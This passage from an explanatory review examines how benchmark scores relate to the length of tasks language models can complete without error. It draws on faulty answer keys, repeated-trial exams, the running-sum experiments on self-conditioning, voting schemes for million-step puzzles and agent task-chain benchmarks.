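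Every model still made genuine mistakes, and on five of the fifteen cleaned tests no model was perfect. Several leading models of January 2025 misread a sentence about someone who stirred coffee with a pen and found that "it got full of ink", taking "it" to mean the pen. Vendrow and colleagues argue that such mistakes persist because, once scores level off at around 90% to 95%, researchers attribute the remaining errors to the answer key and move to a harder test before anyone has had a reason to eliminate the last few per cent.

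Harder tests also have faulty answer keys. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, and found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which looked like a slowdown. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently. About 59% of them had serious faults, such as checks that reject working repairs. If none of those roughly 82 tasks could be passed, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%.

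Flaws in a benchmark can also raise scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them showed that it remembered the software's release notes. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If that estimate is right, a model that scores 80% must pass many of the broken tasks. Some of them have checks so loose that an incomplete fix passes. Neither the slow rise on the old test nor the fast rise on the new one is therefore a reliable measure of progress.

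### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built at Google to measure what single-try scores miss. It has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants, which might rename the objects or rearrange a picture. One original asks how many coffee mugs at the front of an image have no steam rising from them.

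The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries and at least three of four people got it right. They then audited the remaining 251 families and discarded 115 for faults such as ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key. People answered the surviving originals correctly 91% of the time, typically in about a minute, so "easy" here does not mean that everyone always answers correctly.

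Eighteen models answered every question six times. The five most reliable were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer each of the four questions in a family correctly four times, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the family measure.

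The fall from single tries to families is far less steep than multiplying step accuracies would predict, although it may look like the result of that multiplication.

| Model | Single try | Same question, four tries: predicted | Observed | Whole family, sixteen tries: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 91.5% | 97.5% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 84% | 93.8% | 49% | 80.5% |
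| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 76% | 91.5% | 34% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 22% | 52.6% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

The predictions are powers of the single-try score, and they are too low mainly because a model tends to fail the same questions every time. GPT-6.2 Astra got about 2% of the questions wrong on nearly every try and the rest right on nearly every try, so repeating a question added almost no risk of failure. Weaker models were less consistent. Across all eighteen models, about half of the shortfall on families came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it sometimes got right. *CausalDS* (2026) found a similar contrast when three models attempted 45 data-science tasks ten times each. Repetition barely affected GPT-6 Astra's success, while single-run scores overstated the reliability of GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B.

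Multiplying success rates predicts the chance of getting everything right much better across different questions than across repeated tries at one question. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 93.8% of questions correctly on all four tries. If its failures on the four variants in a family were independent, it would do so for every variant in 77.4% of families, and the observed figure was 80.5%. Kelly and colleagues could therefore infer little from a model's failure on one variant about whether it would fail the next. The steps of a flight comparison are more like variants than repeats, since every flight has a different baggage allowance, so errors that a model makes every time it gets a particular question could still accumulate over a long task.

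The exam does not test long tasks, however. Every try starts afresh, without tools, and no answer depends on an earlier one, so a model can neither be misled by its earlier mistakes nor repair them. The selection of questions also makes the error rates higher than they would be in everyday use, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which a text-only agent would not have to interpret. The exam does show that models near the top of the usual scale still fail at tasks most people can do in a minute, and that users cannot tell from a single-try score whether those failures are fixed or random.

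### Why a test score is not a step accuracy

In the formula, horizon length grows steeply once step accuracy passes about 80%. Sinha and colleagues say that leading models now exceed this on many question-answering benchmarks, which "can be considered short tasks", citing Vendrow and colleagues. This treats a test score as if it were step accuracy, so a model that scores 95% would have a horizon of 14 steps.

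But the 95% is an average over different questions, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that such an average does not reveal how success probabilities vary between tasks. A model that has a 5% chance of failing each question gets the same score as one that always fails the same 5% of questions and never fails the rest. On a task that repeats a single kind of question, however, the first has a horizon of 14 steps, while the second either fails at the first step or never fails. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) likewise finds that when models attempt problems many times, the share they eventually solve depends on how single-try success rates are spread across problems, not just on their average.

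The conversion is sound if every step of a long task is a random draw from the test's questions, because the score is then the per-step accuracy, even for a model that always fails the same questions. Both of the 95% models would complete a task of twenty such questions without error 36% of the time. Few real tasks are like this. An agent that compares flights or processes invoices repeats a narrow range of actions, and its error rate on those may be far from its average on the test.

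Vendrow and colleagues found errors concentrated in this way. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made five mistakes on their 274 cleaned GSM8K problems, which would imply a horizon of 38 steps. But when the answer to a division problem was a prime number, 20% of the time the model wrongly rounded it up by one. On a task made only of such divisions, its horizon would be about three steps. Three other models, asked which of two events happened second, named the first event more than 85% of the time.

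With the same concentration, a model's score can rise without any increase in the length of task it can complete. On a test with 950 routine questions and 50 hard ones, a model that gets all the hard ones wrong and makes a mistake on 0.1% of the routine ones scores 94.9%. If its developers teach it to answer 30 of the hard questions, the score rises to 97.9%, but its horizon on a long routine task stays at 693 steps. If they instead cut the routine error rate to 0.01%, the horizon grows to 6,931 steps, but the score rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

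So short benchmarks can hide growth in task length even more thoroughly than Sinha and colleagues' calculation suggests. But the same example also weakens optimistic uses of their argument. A score can stay flat whether or not routine errors are disappearing, so evidence that task length is growing has to come from long tasks.

### When smooth progress looks sudden

Scoring can also distort progress in the other direction, by making steady improvement look sudden. In the early 2020s, researchers reported "emergent abilities", skills that small models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire abruptly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. An exact-match test gives a mark only if every token of the answer is right. If each token is right with probability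 *p*, independently of the others, an answer of *L* tokens earns the mark with probability *p*ᴸ. When *L* is large, this probability stays near zero until *p* is close to 1, then climbs steeply. The expected number of wrong tokens is about *L*(1 − *p*), which falls in a straight line as *p* rises.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four versions of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact-match scoring, the ability to do these sums seemed to appear suddenly in the largest model. When the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn the model's answer into the right one, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero got a few answers right. A small test has too few questions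 to measure a success rate near zero, and the same is true of an error rate near zero. In a survey of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.

Here is the same series of improvements on four scales, using a 20-token answer and treating each token as a step:

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens expected in 20 | Chance that all 20 are right | Horizon at 50% |
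|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% | 3 |
| 90% | 2 | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 1 | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 98% | 693 |

The all-or-nothing column rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, as the score on any fixed-length test does under the simple formula. The score goes from 5% to 95% as the model's horizon grows from about a quarter of the test's length to about 13 times its length, which takes nearly six doublings. Outside that range, the score stays close to 0% or 100% and barely changes as the model improves. Steady improvement in a model's horizon can therefore look like emergence on long answers and stagnation on short ones.

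Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that every sudden ability is an artefact, and some jumps remain under continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored partly trained models on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, using the probability they gave to the right answer and another continuous measure. Improvement still began abruptly once the models' training error fell below a certain level. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) objects that on a word-unscrambling task, token edit distance, which gives credit for nearly correct answers, correlates poorly with exact match, the measure that people "are probably ultimately interested in".

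Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best measure "arguably depends on human preferences", and for a particular user the choice is often clear. Someone who asks a chatbot one question cares about single-try accuracy. A company that lets an agent make a long series of payments unattended cares about the chance that all of them are right, and raising per-payment accuracy from 99% to 99.9% may decide whether it can use the agent. Returns do diminish for an editor who reads every sentence of a machine translation and corrects the bad ones. Raising per-sentence accuracy from 90% to 99% saves 90 corrections in every thousand sentences, and going from 99% to 99.9% saves only nine more.

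## Controlled experiments: a running sum with the plan supplied

Short benchmarks cannot show how long a model can keep working without a mistake, so Sinha and colleagues built a long task out of very easy steps. They hoped it would help settle a dispute about puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, had tested thinking models, which developers train to write out intermediate reasoning before answering. The tests used four kinds of puzzle, each made longer by adding disks, checkers, blocks or passengers. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then dropped to almost zero. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that carry over to larger problems.

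### Why models collapsed on long puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi results seem to fit the view of Sinha and colleagues that models can have the right plan and still make mistakes carrying it out. Since each extra disk doubles the number of moves, even a small error rate makes the success rate appear to collapse. If a single mistake fails the puzzle, a model that gets 99% of moves right would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of seven-disk puzzles and 0.6% of nine-disk puzzles. With 99.9% accuracy, it would still solve only 36% of ten-disk puzzles, which take 1,023 moves.

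In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) made a similar calculation per token and raised two other objections. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because the boat was too small for six or more pairs of passengers. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from a revised version, but replied that the models were already failing with three pairs. Lawsen also noticed that models sometimes cut a long list of moves short to save space. When he asked for a program that prints the moves instead, several models solved the 15-disk puzzle in a small number of trials. This is good evidence that they knew the procedure but no evidence that they could have carried it out, because a computer running the program would make the moves.

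The token limit does not explain most of the failures. Lawsen estimates that a ten-disk solution takes about 10,000 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues also found that the first wrong move came early, at around move 100 of 1,023 with ten disks and around move 40 of 255 with eight.

These early mistakes also fit the simple formula poorly. If a model typically makes its first mistake at around move 100, its error rate is about 0.7% per move. A model with that error rate would solve about 80% of five-disk puzzles, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. It would also get past move 50 in 70% of attempts at a twelve-disk puzzle, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first mistake came before then. So the error rate was not the same for every puzzle, and it seems to have been higher from the start when there were more disks.

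The river-crossing results fit Sinha and colleagues' explanation even less well. With three pairs of passengers, the solution has 11 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four. To fail that soon, a model has to get roughly one move in six wrong, which is hard to describe as an occasional slip in a known procedure. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the puzzle is rare on the web, so the models may have seen few solutions in training. Sinha and colleagues' explanation is plausible for the Tower of Hanoi but probably does not cover all four puzzles.

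Shojaee and colleagues put the solution procedure in the prompt for two of the puzzles, and the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same length. They saw this as a limit on reasoning, since the models could not follow logical steps. But the result also supports Sinha and colleagues' argument, because if supplying the plan makes no difference, a missing plan was probably not what held the models back. The two groups disagree partly about whether following a long procedure exactly should count as reasoning.

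### The running-sum task

Sinha and colleagues wanted a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn (one message and one reply), the experimenter names one or more words. The model looks up their values, adds them to the running total and reports the new total. For example, if "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, a model given both words in the first turn should answer 57. If the next two words are "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), it should answer −39.

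In each step, the model looks up one word and adds its value to the running sum. The named words are the plan, so the model never has to decide what to do next. An experimenter can lengthen the task by adding turns or naming more words in each turn.

Sinha and colleagues scored the answers in three ways:

- **Step accuracy** is the share of runs in which the total changes by the right amount at a given step, even if the previous total was wrong.
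- **Turn accuracy** applies the same rule to a whole turn, which may contain several steps.
- **Task accuracy** is the share of runs that contain no mistake up to that point, and it determines the horizon length.

Suppose the model in the example answers 67 instead of 57 on the first turn, and then −29 on the second. The second turn counts as correct for turn accuracy, because the total went down by 96 as it should have. For task accuracy, the run counts as failed from the first turn onward.

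### Perfect first steps and short runs

The first experiment tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. Each model did 100 runs with one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

Every model except the two smallest got the first step right in all its runs. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Its error rate was almost certainly not constant. A constant rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, and a model with that rate would get 100 first steps right only about 1% of the time. Accuracy per turn also fell steadily as the runs went on.

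Larger models lasted longer in both families. The same was true when Sinha and colleagues let the models reason in writing and gave them ten words per turn. They saw no sign that the gains from size were shrinking, but they did not try to fit a curve with at most four sizes per family.

A benchmark made of first steps would have given five of the seven models the same score of 100%. This is direct experimental evidence that short tests can hide large differences in achievable task length. In the formula, the better model is slightly more accurate at every step, including the first, so a tester could detect the difference with enough questions. But in the experiment, the models also differed in how well they kept their accuracy as the run went on, which first-step questions can't measure, however many are asked.

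*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring each part of a long task only on the runs that reach it. It reports that, on computer tasks with six segments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Claude passed all six segments in 47% of its runs, and GLM did so in 16%.

### Keeping track of the total

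Sinha and colleagues tested the parts of the step separately to find out which was going wrong. Models were almost perfect over many turns when they only looked up a word's value or only added two numbers. When the experimenter supplied the numbers and the model added each one to its own previous total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined faster in the full task, where the model also had to look up each number.

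The models could look up numbers and add them, but they struggled to keep a total up to date while doing something else. A short benchmark that tested each skill separately would not have revealed this weakness. Similarly, a flight-booking assistant might read every baggage allowance correctly and still lose track of which flight is cheapest.

A reply counted as wrong if it broke the required format, whether or not its arithmetic was right. Sinha and colleagues put these failures at around 10%, and higher for Qwen3-8B, which often wrote a whole calculation, such as "39 + 51 = 90", where only the total belonged. The rule is fair because the models were not supposed to write out their working, but it means that the smaller models' horizon lengths partly measure how well they follow instructions.

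### When earlier mistakes lead to later ones

At least two effects could explain why turn accuracy falls during a run. First, a model's context, the text it receives before producing its next word, gets longer with every turn, and long contexts can lower accuracy whatever they contain. Second, the model's earlier errors may lead to more errors. Language models learn by predicting likely continuations of text, and after a series of wrong totals, another wrong total may be a likely continuation. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning.

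To separate the effect of context length from the effect of earlier mistakes, the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer is correct, any loss of accuracy since the first turn must come from the length of the context. If accuracy at turn 100 falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, the mistakes are responsible, because the context length is the same.

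Even with a flawless history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, and it fell further with each increase in the share of planted mistakes. Larger models lost less accuracy as the task got longer. Three very large ones, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they still became less accurate when it contained mistakes, so greater size had not removed self-conditioning.

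When Sinha and colleagues turned on thinking in the Qwen3 models, the effect disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. They offer two possible reasons, but the experiment does not distinguish between them. Thinking models get extra training that rewards correct results, which may weaken the tendency to continue a text in the way it began. The software also deletes a thinking model's reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn more or less afresh.

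Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not have the same benefit, as Gemma3 models still made more mistakes after a history of mistakes. This test is harder to interpret, because changing only the final answers in the history leaves correct reasoning followed by wrong totals, and the model has to deal with the contradiction. Sinha and colleagues therefore also generated flawed reasoning to match the wrong totals, and the effect remained.

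Thinking does not always protect models from their earlier mistakes. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a geometry problem along with a record in which the model had apparently already answered it wrongly. Accuracy fell in all three models, by 37% on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a thinking model, though it was limited to 2,048 tokens of thinking. In three small models, the damage grew almost steadily as the number of planted mistakes rose from one to five.

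A difference between the two experiments may explain the disagreement. Nam and colleagues asked the same question again, so a model could repeat a wrong answer already in its context, and small models often did. After a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question had been planted ten times, it made up at least 75% of the wrong answers from each of seven small models. In the running sum, every turn requires a new total, so there is no old answer to copy. An agent's repeated attempts to fix the same bug are more like Nam and colleagues' experiment.

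### Self-conditioning cannot shorten the horizon

Sinha and colleagues present self-conditioning as a reason models do badly over many turns. But it cannot shorten the horizon as they define it, because it starts only after a mistake, when the run has already failed.

Suppose a model gets 2% of steps wrong while its history is correct, and 20% wrong once it has made a mistake. Its horizon is 35 steps, and would still be 35 if the second error rate were 2% or 90%. But its turn accuracy falls to 87% by turn 50, because by then 63% of runs contain an earlier mistake. A tester who multiplied the average accuracies of successive turns would estimate a horizon of 16 steps instead of 35.

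The short horizons in the first experiment must therefore have come from errors made on a clean history. The causes of these errors include the difficulty of keeping a total and the loss of accuracy as the context grows. For the very large models that stayed almost perfect on a clean history, self-conditioning could greatly reduce turn accuracy without changing the horizon.

A fall in success with length does not show which of these processes caused it. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) argues that a curve of success against length is "evidence about deployment, not about mechanism", and the puzzle results that started the dispute were mostly such curves. The paper recommends experiments that change one thing at a time, as Sinha and colleagues did when they rewrote the histories.

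### Shortening the history

If a long or faulty history causes errors, removing it should help. In the running sum, a model needs only the latest total and the new words, so Sinha and colleagues deleted everything except the most recent turns. Gemma3-12B then sustained the task for longer, and it did better the fewer turns it saw. Any gain in horizon length must have come from the shorter context, because until a run's first mistake there are no mistakes in the history to remove.

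Telling models to check their earlier totals worked less well. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checking filled their context and they failed sooner. Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and often made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went much further with the Tower of Hanoi. They used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves, and made a new request to a model for each move. Each request contained a strategy for the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but no other history. The model returned one move and the resulting position, and both went into the next request. *LEAD* (2026) also isolates the steps of the puzzle like this, to stop errors from building up in the context.

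In preliminary tests by Meyerson and colleagues, the error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks. This helps explain why models did worse from the start on larger puzzles, a question the puzzle dispute left open. Adding disks does not seem to make a single move much harder for a model given the strategy and the current position. The difficulty is probably keeping track of the position over a long answer, as it was with the running total. Both groups tested o3-mini, but Meyerson and colleagues also changed the prompt, for example by asking for the new position after each move, so the comparison is only suggestive.

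A low error rate would not have been enough for a million moves. At one error in 1,000, the chance of a flawless run would be zero for practical purposes. Meyerson and colleagues therefore asked for each move repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a model is right with probability *p* and all its wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

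1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)³).

For a model that is right 99.9% of the time, the vote is wrong about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any mistake over the whole puzzle is 0.1%. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without thinking, completed the puzzle without an error.

The formula assumes that errors on repeated requests are independent, but they were not entirely independent. On some moves the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues found that very long or badly formatted replies were a warning sign of errors. Discarding these replies barely changed the average error rate but removed many of the shared errors.

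Voting helped much less in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, where using the most common of several answers from Gemma3-12B at each turn barely improved its results. Without written reasoning, the model usually failed with two words per turn, and voting cannot help when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. With one word per turn it was usually right, but voting still added little, perhaps because the model based every answer on the same long history. In Meyerson and colleagues' system, by contrast, each request included only the current position and the previous move from earlier in the task.

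This result shows that a model whose own horizon is a few hundred or a few thousand steps can be used to complete a task of a million steps. It depends on someone dividing the work in advance into small steps, each with a short description of the current state and an answer that can be compared with others. Many projects, unlike the Tower of Hanoi, can't be divided this way.

### How many steps in a single turn?

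Most of the experiments so far spread the steps over many turns. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn and still give the right total at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models could add no more than six. DeepSeek-V3 failed at two, while DeepSeek-R1, the thinking model built from it, reached about 200.

The four best-known thinking models in the test differed by a factor of 18 in the task length they could handle. If errors are independent and equally likely at each step, a model that succeeds 80% of the time over *K* steps has an error rate of 1 − 0.8^(1/*K*) per step. The table lists each model's implied error rate and its horizon at the usual 50% threshold.

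| Model (2025) | Steps at 80% success | Implied error rate per step | Implied accuracy per step | Implied horizon at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% | 99.99% | about 6,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.05% | 99.95% | about 1,300 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% | 99.94% | about 1,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% | 99.81% | about 370 |

On a test of single steps, the accuracy of the best and worst of these models would differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point. Over 1,000 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably make about two mistakes and GPT-5 none, a difference too small to be sure of. A task of 1,000 steps would separate them easily, because at these error rates GPT-5 would complete about 90% of its runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 16%.

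The implied error rates are only a summary, because the experiment checked the final total and not each addition. They exclude slips that a thinking model corrected before answering. Some failures may also have had a single cause, such as reaching the token limit. The thinking models could write up to 32,000 tokens per turn, which is fewer than 15 per step for a list of 2,176 words.

To save money, Sinha and colleagues gave the leading models only 20 to 50 runs, so the results also depend a good deal on chance. If a model succeeds in 16 of 20 runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The small difference between Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4 therefore means very little, but GPT-5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is much too large to dismiss as chance.

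These rates also cannot be carried over to a task with many turns. Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of steps fixed, varied the number of steps per turn, and found that no setting suited every model. Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns. Gemma3-12B did best with very short or very long turns and badly in between. Per-step accuracy in this task therefore depends partly on how the steps are divided into turns, even though the steps themselves are identical.

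### Later models and harder tests

All four models in the table date from 2025, and their developers had released newer ones by the time Sinha and colleagues presented the paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference in April 2026. Nobody appears to have published running-sum results for the leading models of 2026. In autumn 2025, a blogger ran the code on some cheaper models, with 100 runs of 500 steps for each. *AI Hedonic Treadmill* (2025) reports scores of 93% for GLM-4 32B, 75% for Grok 4 Fast and 49% for GPT-OSS 120B. The post does not explain how it averages these scores over a run, so they cannot safely be converted into error rates. The scores do confirm that the task still separated models that were all much better than those in the first experiment.

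Thinking models do less well on some newer, related tests. *LongCoT* is a set of 2,500 problems in mathematics, chemistry, chess and other fields that take tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning or more. According to the paper, leading models can handle each step on its own, but GPT-5.2 solved only 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. Some of these failures could be failures of planning, though, because a model has to work out a path through a network of connected steps.

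*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) goes further and argues that long reasoning causes errors in tasks where a model must track an exact state. Accuracy in its tests was 78% at 10 steps, 34% at 30 and under 10% at 50. With a constant error rate per step, accuracy would have fallen only to 47% at 30 steps and 29% at 50, so the error rate must have risen with length. The paper recommends handing such work to a conventional program after about 20 steps.

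This is hard to reconcile with a model that adds up 2,176 numbers, unless the type of task matters a great deal, which it may. Guo and colleagues used puzzles that a simple search program can solve, so a model may have had to work out the plan as well as carry it out, while the running sum supplies the plan. A running sum also requires a model to keep track of only a single number, while other puzzles require it to remember a whole arrangement of pieces. The 2025 horizons in the table are best read as results for one very easy kind of step.

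### How far a running sum resembles real work

Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long practical work, partly because an agent on a real project may have several correct plans to choose from. In the running sum, by contrast, using the wrong word almost always gives the wrong total.

The scoring gives no credit for recovery. A model that notices an error at turn 20 and reports the correct total from turn 21 onwards has still failed at turn 20. This scoring suits tasks where errors are hard to undo, such as bank transfers, better than tasks where they can be corrected later, such as drafting a report. The results also describe particular models rather than language models in general, and Sinha and colleagues accept that training on this kind of task might change the results.

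They were more concerned that the single-turn version might not require steps at all. Addition can be done in any order, so in theory a model could learn to add a whole list at once inside its network. A high score would then be no evidence that the model can carry out a long sequence of steps. The multi-turn version avoids this problem because the model has to report each total before it receives the next word.

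As a check, they replaced the numbers with two-by-two matrices, which are grids of four numbers, and asked for the product of a chain of them. Most computer scientists believe that this problem does not allow the same shortcut. In 50 runs per model, the pattern was the same as before: without written reasoning, the models could not multiply even two matrices, and with it they could handle much longer chains. Each multiplication involves several smaller sums, so the chain lengths are not comparable with the number of steps in the table. Still, the advantage of thinking models does not seem to be specific to addition.

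Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs by agents, using other researchers' notes on three benchmarks. They judged that something like it appeared in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. In these runs, the agent typically kept repeating an action that had already failed. Nobody reran the tasks with the mistakes removed from the history, as was done in the running-sum experiment, so an agent may have repeated an action only because it couldn't find a better one.

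## Agents on long chains of work: does success equal the product of the steps?

In the running sum, one wrong total failed the run. Agents, which are language models that use tools over many turns, can often recover from a mistake by reading an error message, trying again or reaching the goal by another route. Multiplying the success rates of the steps may therefore give a poor estimate of an agent's success on a long task. Researchers can test this by measuring an agent on each part of a job separately and then on the whole job.

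*APIFlow-Bench* does this for 19 models. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests one program can send another to get data or make a change. A team at Postman, a company that sells tools for working with APIs, generated 13 simulated services, or "worlds", and 241 subtasks in them. A typical subtask starts with a fault, such as a nightly download that failed because its access token expired. Here the error message includes the address that issues a new token, and the agent has to renew the token, fetch the latest reading and report it with its reference number. The team also joined subtasks into 226 chains of up to 20, and ran every model five times on each subtask and chain.

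The models passed 93% of single subtasks and 74% of 20-subtask chains. If the subtasks in a chain had succeeded or failed independently, each at its own measured rate, the models would have passed 41% of those chains. On two-subtask chains, the prediction and the result were both 84%, so the gap grew with length. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks, so with independent steps it would have passed 0.949²⁰, or 35%, of the 20-subtask chains, but it passed 73%.

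### Why lenient grading weakens the result

The Postman team offers two explanations for the gap. The intermediate steps may be graded leniently, and success may cluster, so that a model that handles the early part of a chain tends to handle the rest.

An agent passes a chain if its final answer is correct and the service ends in the right state. The grader checks an earlier subtask only if the end result depends on it. The independent-step prediction is the chance that all twenty subtasks succeed, so it measures something different from the pass rate. Successful runs on the 20-subtask chains took a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask, so the agents almost certainly did not do twenty separate jobs.

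By a rough calculation, GPT-5.5 and the weakest model, GPT-5.4 mini, did about as well on 20-subtask chains as multiplying the success rates of single subtasks predicts for chains of two or three. In the nine worlds behind the 74% figure, GPT-5.5 passed 89% of the long chains, and two subtasks at 94.9% each would give 90%. GPT-5.4 mini passed 77% of single subtasks and 53% of these chains, which is between the product for two subtasks (59%) and for three (45%).

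The team's choice of chains also matters. Only eleven worlds reached the full length of 20, and in two of those, no model passed the longest chain in any of 95 attempts. Including these two worlds lowers the pass rate from 74% to 61%. In both, the grader checks intermediate steps that the instructions do not mention. A reference solution does pass, and the team leaves open whether the instructions or the models caused the failures. The 74% comes from the worlds where the grader was least strict about intermediate steps.

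### Success that clusters

The failures were concentrated in two of the nine remaining worlds, where the models passed only 21 of 190 attempts at the longest chain. In the other seven they passed 615 of 665, or 92.5%, almost the same rate as on single subtasks. In nearly all the failures in the two hard worlds, the agent left the service in the right state but gave a final answer that the grader rejected, for example because a value was wrong or a field was missing. The agents did not gradually get worse as a chain went on, and the team describes a longer chain as exposing an agent to more places where something can go wrong.

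The pooled result seems more likely to have beaten the prediction because agents skipped subtasks they would have failed, or failed them without consequence, than because their failures clustered. Clustering alone could explain the result only if a model's failures on twenty different subtasks fell largely in the same few runs. Differences between worlds do not explain it, because the team multiplied each model's success rates separately within each world.

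The averages are also uncertain because there are so few worlds. With one hard world instead of two, the 74% would have been about 83%, and with three it would have been about 65%. The team gives a 90% confidence interval of 45.5% to 90.9% for GPT-5.5's 73%. Even the low end is above the predicted 35%, so the gap is probably real for chains graded this way.

Models differed more in how consistently they passed tasks than in how many they could pass at all. Over all 467 tasks, the share that a model passed at least once in five attempts ranged from 85% to 92%, while the share it passed all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. GPT-5.4 mini passed 68.5% of its attempts. If attempts at the same task were independent, it would have passed all five on about 15% of tasks. It did so on 42%, so requiring five passes lowered its pass rate less than the product suggests, though still substantially.

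Postman has a commercial interest in the subject, but it has published the answer keys and all 44,362 transcripts, so others can check the grading.

### A study that finds the product after all

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that agents' success declines geometrically, as the product predicts. Mittal gave nine models four kinds of artificial task: keeping several account balances up to date, following a variable through a series of reassignments, applying a list of edits to a short text, and finding a way along a hidden chain of nodes. Only the last is fully an agent task, because the model must inspect each node with a tool to find the next.

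Mittal fitted three curves to the results for each of the 36 combinations of model and task: geometric decline, a straight line, and a plateau followed by a sudden drop. The geometric curve fitted best in 28, but on the hidden-chain task even the best of the three often fitted poorly. If the error rate per hop were constant, success at 16 hops would be the square of success at eight.

| Model | Success at 8 hops | Predicted at 16 | Observed at 16 |
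|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 76% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 45% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 45% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 4% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 2% | 33% |

The three strongest models did worse than predicted. Qwen2.5-7B did better on 16 hops than on eight, which no constant error rate can produce. Every success rate is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs for each, so some of the scatter is chance. But chance could not plausibly explain the collapse of Qwen2.5-72B.

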